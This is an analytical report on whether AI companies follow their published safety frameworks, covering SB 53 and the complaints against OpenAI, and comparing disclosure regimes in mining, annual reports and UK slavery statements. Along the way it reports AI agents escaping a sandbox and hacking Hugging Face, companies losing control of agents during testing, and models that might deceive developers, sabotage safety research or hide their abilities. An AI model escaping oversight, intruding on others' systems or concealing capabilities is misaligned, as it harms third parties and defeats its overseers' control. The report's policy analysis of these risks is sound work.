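Researchers who want to compare many companies usually have only published material to work with. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered areas such as testing, security and research on risks to society. The researchers used the commitments' own wording to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team discussed the remaining cases.

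The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%, while Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the company scores they describe fit the lower figure.

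A zero on this scale means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score.

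A company can therefore score highly even if it has broken a promise. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research although Fortune had reported seven months earlier that the company had failed to give its Superalignment team the promised computing power. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. Less than eight months after the cut-off date, Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules. Both points were consistent with the scoring method, because Wang and colleagues had decided to give credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something contradictory. They recommended that companies making such commitments publish a verifiable account, perhaps six months later, of what they did about each one.

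### How leaks and invitations bias the evidence

Few employees would risk their jobs to leak a rulebook that matched their company's public policy, and few editors would print a story about it. Leaks therefore make contradictions look more common than they are. Leaked contradictions also tend to be the ones that shock people immediately. Anyone can see what is wrong with a rule that allows romantic chats with children. Larkfield's rule about tests from the past 30 days could do more harm, but a reporter would need several paragraphs to explain why it mattered.

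Coverage is also uneven between companies. The disputes about computing power, the charter and the Preparedness team all concern OpenAI. None of the leaked records comes from Google DeepMind or xAI, but the lack of leaks is not evidence that those companies' internal rules match their public ones.

Invited reviews probably err in the other direction, because a company that knows its internal records contradict its promises has little reason to show them to METR. The four companies in METR's pilot on internal AI agents could have withdrawn at any time before approving the use of their information, without METR disclosing it. METR also admitted that it needed good relations with the companies. It contested redactions only when it thought they mattered a good deal, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

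The serious contradiction at Meta became public through a leak, and the smaller faults at Anthropic through a published review. Leaks and reviews tend to reveal different kinds of problems. These cases don't show that Meta's documents are generally worse, because nobody has published a comparable review of Meta's risk assessments or leaked Anthropic's launch rules. A fairer comparison would need someone who could choose which records to read at each company without depending on its goodwill. Audits required by law might eventually make this possible.

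## How laws that require publication change what companies write

Before 2026, no law specifically required American AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) changed this when it took effect on 1 January that year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models. Once breaking a published rule can bring a fine, a company may follow the rule more carefully, as supporters of such laws expect, or publish a weaker one, as critics expect.

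### What SB 53 requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from its own use of its models. The law doesn't specify how low the thresholds must be or how strong the safeguards must be. A company that wrote "we may consult outside experts as appropriate" would arguably have described its approach to outside assessment.

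A company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This rule would probably have required Meta to explain why it quietly narrowed its framework in March 2025. But the law doesn't require a list of changes. A company that rewrites its whole framework could justify the rewrite in general terms and leave readers to find the promises it dropped, as Zhu found companies often did.

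When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it did under its framework, their results and the role outsiders played. It can include these summaries in a system card. The company's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the company partly determines when it owes a new report. This could matter in cases like one in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the findings of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. For seven days, users apparently had access to an unannounced Google model while Google pointed to its evaluation of the model's predecessor.

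The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk and whether it follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If Larkfield promises in its framework to test the final model and then releases a version it hasn't tested, it has broken its duty to follow the framework, whatever its staff believed. If a press officer then says that Larkfield kept all its rules, that statement is illegal too, unless the officer believed it on reasonable grounds. Larkfield's lawyers might point to the 30-day rule in the launch manual as evidence of how the company had always understood "final model".

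Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the missing text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions years after a release. The duty to keep text covers only passages that a company removed from a published document, so it would not require Larkfield to keep its launch manual.

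Some information goes only to the state. A company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law and limits them to officials who need to see them. The state can therefore learn about dangers from unreleased models that the public never hears about. This may bring what a company tells its regulator closer to the plan it actually follows, without changing what it publishes.

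Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law defines these narrowly. The definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling the gap a mistake.

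OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the head of another AI company said that such rules might be necessary and might also protect OpenAI from smaller rivals that could not afford them.

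### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold as California's law and also requires companies to publish a safety framework. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois was the first state to pass such a requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California, a company must describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each model, but it doesn't have to hire any.

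The European Union's code of practice gives the regulator more information than it gives the public. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office their frameworks and their reports on individual models, and publish summaries where necessary. A company may write more frankly for an official than for its competitors and the press. But the AI Office has to notice any problems itself, because outside researchers may see only the summary.

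OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is meant to satisfy both California and European law, so SB 53 requires the company to follow only the public summary of its longer European document. If the longer version contains a stricter rule, California has no obvious way to enforce it.

### Separate documents for the law

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet it and other legal requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sorts models into capability tiers and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

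Critics of disclosure laws could have predicted that a company's lawyers would put what it is sure to do in the binding document and leave its more ambitious promises in a voluntary one that it can change. Anthropic wrote at the time that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition increased. Two months later, it removed the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy. It explained the change openly and at length. SB 53's duty to follow a framework did not prevent the change because Anthropic had kept that policy separate from its legal one.

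A more favourable explanation for having two documents is that Anthropic revises its voluntary policy often, and a legal document would be poorly suited to so much experimentation. Karnofsky objected to using one text as both promise and plan. With two documents, the compliance framework can contain the promise while the voluntary policy keeps changing. This helps outsiders only if they know which document contains the promise and the promise covers what they care about most.

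OpenAI's compliance document also shows signs of legal drafting. It puts the company's legal department in charge of updates. OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, and it estimates risks by tier "where appropriate and practicable". The tiers for harmful manipulation are "exploratory", as are the tiers for loss of control, except those for AI that improves itself.

But the legal document also covers more dangers than the Preparedness Framework prioritizes. It adds manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons, and forms of loss of control other than self-improvement, largely because the European code treats these as major risks. The law led OpenAI to write about more subjects, though often in less definite language. Some of that caution may reflect real uncertainty, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model could escape human control.

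The laws allow companies to keep a single framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for one document that aims to satisfy both California and the European code, and it marks which set of rules each clause came from. METR warned that it did not consider the template state-of-the-art or believe it would reduce risks to an acceptable level, and that the template was not what it would recommend if there were no regulation.

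xAI's experience shows why a lawyer might advise a company to be vague. In August 2025 it promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Few companies had published a promise that outsiders could check so easily. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. The Midas Project answered that a model that acts on its own while it writes software may pose a greater danger of loss of control, not a smaller one. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported the breach in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, and suggested that xAI take heed.

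The law was not yet in force, so xAI faced only criticism. If xAI had made the same promise and release in 2026, it might have been fined. A rival that had promised only to "consider" its honesty results would have faced little risk in either year.

### What a company would choose to promise

An invented example shows when a legal duty improves safety and when it only makes companies promise less. A company is sure it can carry out five safety measures and has a 60% chance of carrying out each of five more. It gains 2 units of goodwill for every measure it publishes. It loses 1 unit for breaking a voluntary promise and 10 for breaking one the law required it to keep.

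The company has a 40% chance of failing at each of the five uncertain measures. Without the law, a promise to carry out one of these measures is worth 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 units on average, so the company publishes all ten measures and expects to break two promises. Under the law, the same promise is worth 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2 units, so the company publishes only the five measures it is sure of and expects to break none. Its record now looks perfect, but it still carries out eight of the ten measures on average.

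Suppose the company can raise its chance of success from 60% to 85% by working harder on an uncertain measure. A legally binding promise is then worth 2 − 0.15 × 10 = 0.5 units. If the extra work costs less than that, the company publishes all ten measures and carries out 9.25 of them on average. It expects to break 0.75 promises, more than the cautious company with five promises, but it does more for safety.

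The size of the penalty matters in a less obvious way:

| Cost of a broken promise | Value of an uncertain promise | Value after extra work, before its cost | Most the company would pay for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 1, the company gains little by working harder. With a penalty of 10, it can avoid the risk by making no promise, so it will pay no more than the 0.5 units that a safer promise would earn. It would spend the most at a penalty of 5, which makes failure expensive but still leaves the promise worth making. Lawmakers who keep raising fines could therefore get shorter frameworks and less safety work.

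The result changes again if the company can publish a second document. It can put its five certain measures in a compliance framework and the five uncertain ones in a voluntary policy, where each is again worth 1.6 units. It will then spend no more than 0.25 units on extra work, the same limit as before the law. In this example, the law improves practice only if the company can't move its uncertain promises elsewhere, or if readers value a binding promise much more than a voluntary one.

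Real companies have less freedom than this one because SB 53 makes them write something about each of the ten subjects. They can weaken a promise more easily than they can leave out the topic. The real penalty may also be nearer to 1 than to 10. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that must publish a framework. A company that expects the state to discover only one breach in ten would also treat a penalty of 10 as if it were 1. However, bad publicity may hurt a company more than the fine.

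### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so. OpenAI took this precaution without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

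Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating for cybersecurity also called for safeguards in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It had explained this in the system card. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

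The reply has two weaknesses. OpenAI published its clarification with the model, although it could have corrected the framework beforehand, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on imperfect substitutes. It used these to conclude that the danger was absent and the extra safeguards were unnecessary, whereas it had assumed that the danger was present when it was unsure about the model's cyber capability.

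That does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The people who wrote the rule may have worded it unclearly by accident and meant what OpenAI later said they meant. Dated drafts or internal emails from before the release could settle the matter by showing how staff understood the rule when it had no consequences for a launch. The California Attorney General's Office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint was public by early December.

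The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose and change its own rules, as long as it follows them and is honest about them. Three months later OpenAI published its compliance framework, which does not contain the disputed rule. There is no evidence that the complaint led to this, but a similar complaint would probably be harder to bring now.

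The Midas Project based its next complaint, in September, on the new document. It listed three releases since May (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra) for which OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any of the compliance framework's four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance.

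For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be mostly a difference in name. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" under its voluntary framework, and the top tier in the compliance framework describes much the same abilities. The omission is more serious for loss of control. The Hugging Face break-in had happened that same summer, and according to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control as such, although OpenAI does test for self-improvement, which is part of that category.

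OpenAI could defend itself by citing the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" or by arguing that the tiers for loss of control were only exploratory. If a court accepted either defense, the cautious drafting would have protected the company. The staff who prepared the system cards evidently kept using the framework they already knew. Larkfield's lawyer and testers also worked from different documents, but OpenAI had published both of its documents, so an outsider could compare them and see the difference.

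### Investigators with legal powers

California has acted against OpenAI, but not visibly over either complaint. In August 2026 it announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 29 September it subpoenaed the company, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

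In its suit, the state nevertheless alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If that is right, OpenAI broke suitable internal rules, which is a different fault from following a private plan weaker than its public one. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court.

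According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, which the public had not known before the investigation. The state also says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. An investigator can use a subpoena to demand records that reporters and invited reviewers cannot, but a company can resist for months.

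The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, is conducting its own inquiry. It confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic expected the inquiry might bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The commission has not announced any findings.

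The commission is using its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies whether or not a safety document was compulsory. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the compliance framework. A company that moves a promise into a voluntary policy escapes the duty to keep it, but therefore still risks a penalty if it misleads people about what it is doing. In the invented example, a company would then lose more than 1 by breaking some voluntary promises.

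### Whistleblowers and compliance reviews

Employees are often the only people who can tell an investigator what to ask for. SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers or violations of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkfield's testers would probably qualify, but an engineer on the billing system who noticed that the company had skipped a test might not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people covered, which made the protection narrower than many had wanted.

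The state keeps these employees' reports out of public records, but from 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymous totals each year. The public may learn how many employees complained without learning which company they worked for, though the state could investigate the individual complaints. For an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement, describing an internal launch manual to the state is still safer than describing it to a reporter.

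Paid outside reviewers could check companies more regularly. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed that an independent reviewer assess whether a company follows its own framework. They focused on voluntary reviews but thought much of their analysis might apply to compulsory ones, such as the later Illinois audits. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had already promised to commission reviews of this kind.

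Homewood and colleagues described three versions of an outside review. In the least demanding, a large accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts. The company announces that a review took place, and no launch has to wait for the result. In the middle version, the accountants work with a firm that tests AI models, read internal procedures and interview staff every year. The company publishes the overall result and delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas. In the fullest version, the reviewers also examine the technical systems and how staff carry out the procedures, and the public gets a summary report.

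At Larkfield, the least demanding review would find nothing wrong, because neither the website nor the organisation chart mentions the 30-day rule. A reviewer who read internal procedures would find the launch manual. The lapse in March, when testers ran out of time, would appear only in operational records. For the fullest review, Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the framework into a list of specific controls. "We test the final model before release" might become a requirement that the version number in the test log match that of the released model. To write that control, Larkfield would have to decide what "final" means before a launch depended on the answer. OpenAI might have avoided its dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex the same way.

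Reviews take up managers' and engineers' time, and a reviewer who sees security arrangements could leak or misuse them. Staff may also hold back if they think a reviewer will tell their managers what they say. Homewood and colleagues think companies can limit these problems by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and keeping the most sensitive material in supervised rooms. They also expect some employees to tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, which would help the managers as much as the public.

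An *adequacy* review, unlike a compliance review, assesses whether the framework would keep people safe if the company followed it. In the invented example, the company that cut its promises from ten to five would pass a compliance review every year. Coggins and colleagues thought OpenAI's voluntary framework required nothing of the company, and a reviewer who agreed would have very little to check. Lawmakers who require only compliance audits give companies another reason to promise less. If auditors also had to report which promises a company had removed since the previous year, it would be harder for the company to cut them unnoticed.

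## What compulsory disclosure did in mining, company accounts and supply chains

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether it has changed how AI companies behave or only what they write. Researchers have had longer to study older disclosure laws. After an American rule required companies to include mine safety records in their reports to investors, injuries fell. New requirements for American annual reports made them longer and more repetitive, and a British law on slavery in supply chains produced thousands of statements but little visible change in practice.

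### Mine safety records

American mine operators must report safety information to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency that publishes it on its website. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, required publicly traded companies that own mines to report much of the same information to investors. Their annual and quarterly reports must include injuries and safety citations (inspectors' findings that a mine broke a rule). The companies must also make a separate filing whenever a mine receives an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees these filings, adopted its rules for them in December 2011, according to ISHN's *Wall Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records* (2011).

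Because the records were already public, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could estimate the effect of repeating the same facts in financial reports. The study compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. The same federal safety agency oversaw both groups, so a change that affected all mines equally would not have produced a difference between them.

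At the mines under the new rule, citations were about 11% lower than they would otherwise have been, injuries 13% lower and productivity 0.9% lower. These figures come from Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from the business school where some of the researchers worked.

A company can also lower its injury count by discouraging workers from reporting injuries. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because citations, which inspectors issue, fell too. The lower productivity also suggests that work underground changed, since extra precautions take time and managers who only hid injuries would have had no reason to slow the work. But mines were not assigned to the two groups at random, and listed companies may have come under other new pressures in the same years.

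Investors' reactions help explain the improvement. Mutual funds cut their ownership of a company more than twice as much when it announced an imminent danger order in an SEC filing as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The median share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. The researchers called SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community". The agency's website was already public, but many investors may not have known about it or may have found its data hard to use.

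### The growth of annual reports

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined almost 76,000 10-Ks, the annual reports that listed American companies file with the SEC, from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The number of words in sentences that appeared more than once in the same report rose from 800 to almost 3,300. Standard wording, defined as sentences containing a four-word phrase that at least three-quarters of all companies used that year, roughly tripled. So did wording carried over from the previous year. The reports also came to contain fewer names, dates and figures relative to their length.

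To find out what companies had added, Dyer and colleagues used a program that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together. Three of its 150 topics grew far more than the rest: the "fair value" of assets, the internal controls that guard against errors in the accounts, and risk factors. Each grew sharply when a new requirement took effect. The researchers also checked about 16,000 reports from companies outside the United States, which were exempt from the American rules on internal controls and risk factors. Those reports contained almost nothing on either topic before or after the rules changed, which is good evidence that the requirements caused the extra text.

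It is less clear how much of the total growth the new requirements caused. Dyer and colleagues attribute virtually all of it to the three topics, but these added almost 10,000 words to the typical report, which grew by about 27,000. Some of the difference may arise because the median lengths of separate topics need not add up to the median length of a whole report. It is safer to credit the new requirements with a large part of the growth than with virtually all of it. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, accepted that new reporting standards drove the trend but warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding.

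The results for risk factors are the most relevant to AI. Before 2005, companies could choose whether to describe their risks in the 10-K, and those with volatile share prices already wrote a good deal. When the SEC made the section compulsory, the safest companies added the most. Their text was more repetitive, used more standard wording and had fewer figures than that of risky companies. Investors could no longer learn anything from a company's choice to write about its risks, because every company had to.

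Standard wording can still describe real work. Text on internal controls was the most uniform, with 87% of it in standard sentences in the median report, partly because the law specified what companies and their auditors had to report. An auditor who signs a stock paragraph may have spent weeks checking the accounts. Dyer and colleagues measured only the wording, so their study cannot show whether companies' controls improved.

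### Specific and generic warnings

Vague warnings can be useful to the company that writes them. Allen Huang and Amy Zang found that the legal language of compulsory risk disclosures helps protect companies from lawsuits, according to HKUST (2022), the Hong Kong university where they work. A company therefore has a reason to mention every risk it can think of, even if it says little about each. The SEC has pushed companies to be more specific. One of its reviewers told Eagle Materials, a building materials company, that a warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic".

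Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, tested whether investors benefit more from specific warnings. They counted the names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in each risk section and divided the total by the section's length. By this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" would score higher than a statement that a geographic segment relied on one supplier. Larkfield's sentence "We test the final model before release" would score zero. Adding the test dates and the percentage of tests the model failed would raise its score.

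Across 14,865 reports from 2006 to 2011, share prices moved more in the days around publication when the risk section was more specific. The difference was small, as a typical increase in specificity (one standard deviation) added 0.08 percentage points to an average movement of 4%. The effect came mainly from figures and dates, while names made no clear difference. Companies' specificity scores in 2006 had no relationship with their price movements from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, which suggests that the scores were not just picking out companies whose prices always moved more.

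Specific warnings also seemed to help professional analysts. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, requires its analysts to estimate what a share will be worth if things go well and if they go badly. A wide gap between the two estimates ought to mean the share's value is hard to predict. Hope and colleagues found the gap was a reliable guide for companies with the most specific risk sections, but not for those with the least specific.

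Companies with more commercial secrets to protect wrote vaguer risk sections. The researchers used research and development spending as a sign of such secrets, and found that investors reacted to specificity only at companies that reported no research and development spending. AI companies spend heavily on research, which is a reason to expect vague documents from them even where the law requires a description.

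Investors may also miss information that companies have disclosed. BloombergQuint's *10-K Company Filings Are Actually Worth Reading* describes research in which changes to the text of a 10-K predicted later changes in the company's share price, although the price barely moved when the report came out. To help readers, the SEC requires a two-page summary of any risk section longer than 15 pages. Such a summary made no difference in an experiment with 100 small investors, described in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots*. A list of changes since the previous year might be more useful.

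### Slavery statements in Britain

The Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses in the UK with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish an annual statement on what they are doing to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The board must approve the statement, and the company must link to it from its homepage. Official guidance recommends covering six subjects, such as risk assessment and staff training, but the Act does not require this. Lawmakers hoped that campaigners, customers and investors would read the statements and put pressure on companies with poor ones.

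Many companies did not comply with the reporting requirement in the UK's Modern Slavery Act. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021) drew on 16,000 statements from the first five years and put non-compliance at 40%. No company had received an injunction or an administrative penalty for failing to report. The *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act* estimated non-compliance at more than a third and reported that businesses and campaigners both blamed weak enforcement and confusion over what the law required. Large listed companies did better, as Young and Gad (2022), in *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK*, looked for statements from 100 of them and found that 12 had none.

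Young and Gad called the statements "largely descriptive and superficial". Their figures show companies describing procedures far more often than results:

| What the company disclosed | Share of the 100 companies |
|---|---|
| It assesses slavery risks in its supply chain | 70% |
| It monitors suppliers, with results | 57% |
| At least one performance indicator, with a reason for using it | 39% |
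| An action plan based on the risks it found | 28% |
| Results against its indicators | 25% |
| Direct contact with workers in the supply chain | 18% |
| Work with suppliers to improve conditions | 15% |
| Decisions based on its indicators | 12% |

The chief executive or board chair had signed 80% of the statements, but only 13 of the companies mentioned forced labour in the part of the annual report where directors explain how they have considered employees, suppliers and others. Young and Gad concluded that companies often treated the slavery statement as a compliance exercise. A chief executive's signature on an AI safety framework may likewise be weak evidence that the framework affects big decisions.

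It is harder to establish whether the Act changed practice. *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021), the centre's full report, found that a cluster of leading companies had done more because of the Act, but that most had not significantly improved their policies, practice or performance. The centre campaigns for stricter laws, and it judged companies largely by their own statements, so it could have missed improvements they never described. Unlike the mining study, the report had no comparison group.

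The British government has since reached a similar view. In November 2026 the business secretary called the existing approach "overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures" in *Responsible Business Conduct* (Reynolds, 2026). He promised a law to make businesses with a turnover above £350 million identify and address human rights abuses in their supply chains. A regulator could order goods made with forced labour off the market if the company had not met its duties. The separate *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, which passed from the Commons to the Lords that month, has clauses on the content, approval and enforcement of slavery statements.

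### Counted events and described intentions

Mining companies had to publish counts of past events, which anyone could check against the agency's website and compare with the previous year's figures. The slavery statements mostly described policies and intentions, and figures can't disprove a company's claim that it takes forced labour seriously.

| | Mine safety records | Risk factors in annual reports | Slavery statements |
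|---|---|---|---|
| What companies published | Counts of injuries and citations | Descriptions of what might go wrong | Descriptions of policies and procedures |
| Who could check | Federal inspectors, and anyone with access to the agency's website | SEC reviewers, and shareholders' lawyers after a loss | Mainly campaigners and researchers |
| What a false statement could cost | Legal action, with a public record as evidence | Lawsuits, though a general warning is hard to prove false | Very little in practice |
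| What researchers observed | Fewer injuries and citations | Longer text with more standard wording | Little improvement outside a leading group |

The improvement in mining should not be credited to counting alone, because the mining rule also had independent inspectors, an attentive audience and a legal penalty for lying. The British law was weak on all three. A law that required companies to count cases of slavery might have failed too, because a company that never looks for forced labour can truthfully report that it found none. Mining is the only one of the three fields in which the researchers measured conduct against a comparison group. The other studies are good evidence of what companies wrote but much weaker evidence of what they did.

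### Which AI documents resemble the mining records

Incident reports are the AI safety documents most like the mining disclosures. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim can confirm it. But California and New York require companies to send these reports to the state, while the mining rule worked by drawing investors' attention to records that the government already held. A closer equivalent would be a table of incidents in the quarterly reports of listed companies such as Meta. Even then, investors might not react as they did to mining accidents, because a break-in might impress some buyers by showing what the AI agent can do.

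AI incidents are also easier to miss than injuries. A miner's colleagues see him break a leg, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both missed break-ins by their own models at the time. A company with weak monitoring could therefore report fewer incidents than a careful one. If investors punished companies for reporting many incidents, companies would have a reason to monitor less closely, unless inspectors could examine the logs.

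Mine injuries are common enough for researchers to detect a 13% fall, but the worst AI harms are too rare to count. An AI company could go ten years without a catastrophe through luck, just as the Nimrod flew for decades before its fatal fire. Smaller failures would be more informative. If OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing as often as California alleges, outsiders could follow the quarterly trend. A falling count would suggest that catastrophes had become less likely only if they have the same causes as the smaller failures, and nobody knows whether they do.

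System cards contain many figures, which Hope and colleagues found were the most informative part of a risk section, but AI companies usually design and run the tests that produce them. Anthropic's "0 of 16 participants" was as specific as an injury count, yet METR still thought the figure overstated the result.

Safety frameworks are much more like the slavery statements. Companies describe their procedures, choose their own measures and decide how firmly to word them. As more companies have to publish frameworks, newcomers will probably borrow standard wording, as low-risk companies did in their annual reports. But AI frameworks are probably better than the British experience suggests. So few AI companies are subject to SB 53 that outsiders would quickly notice a missing framework, and California can fine a company that does not follow its own framework.

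A company could also use counts to show whether it kept some of the promises in its framework. Larkfield could publish how many models it released in a year and how many of those it had tested in their final version, and an auditor could check both numbers.
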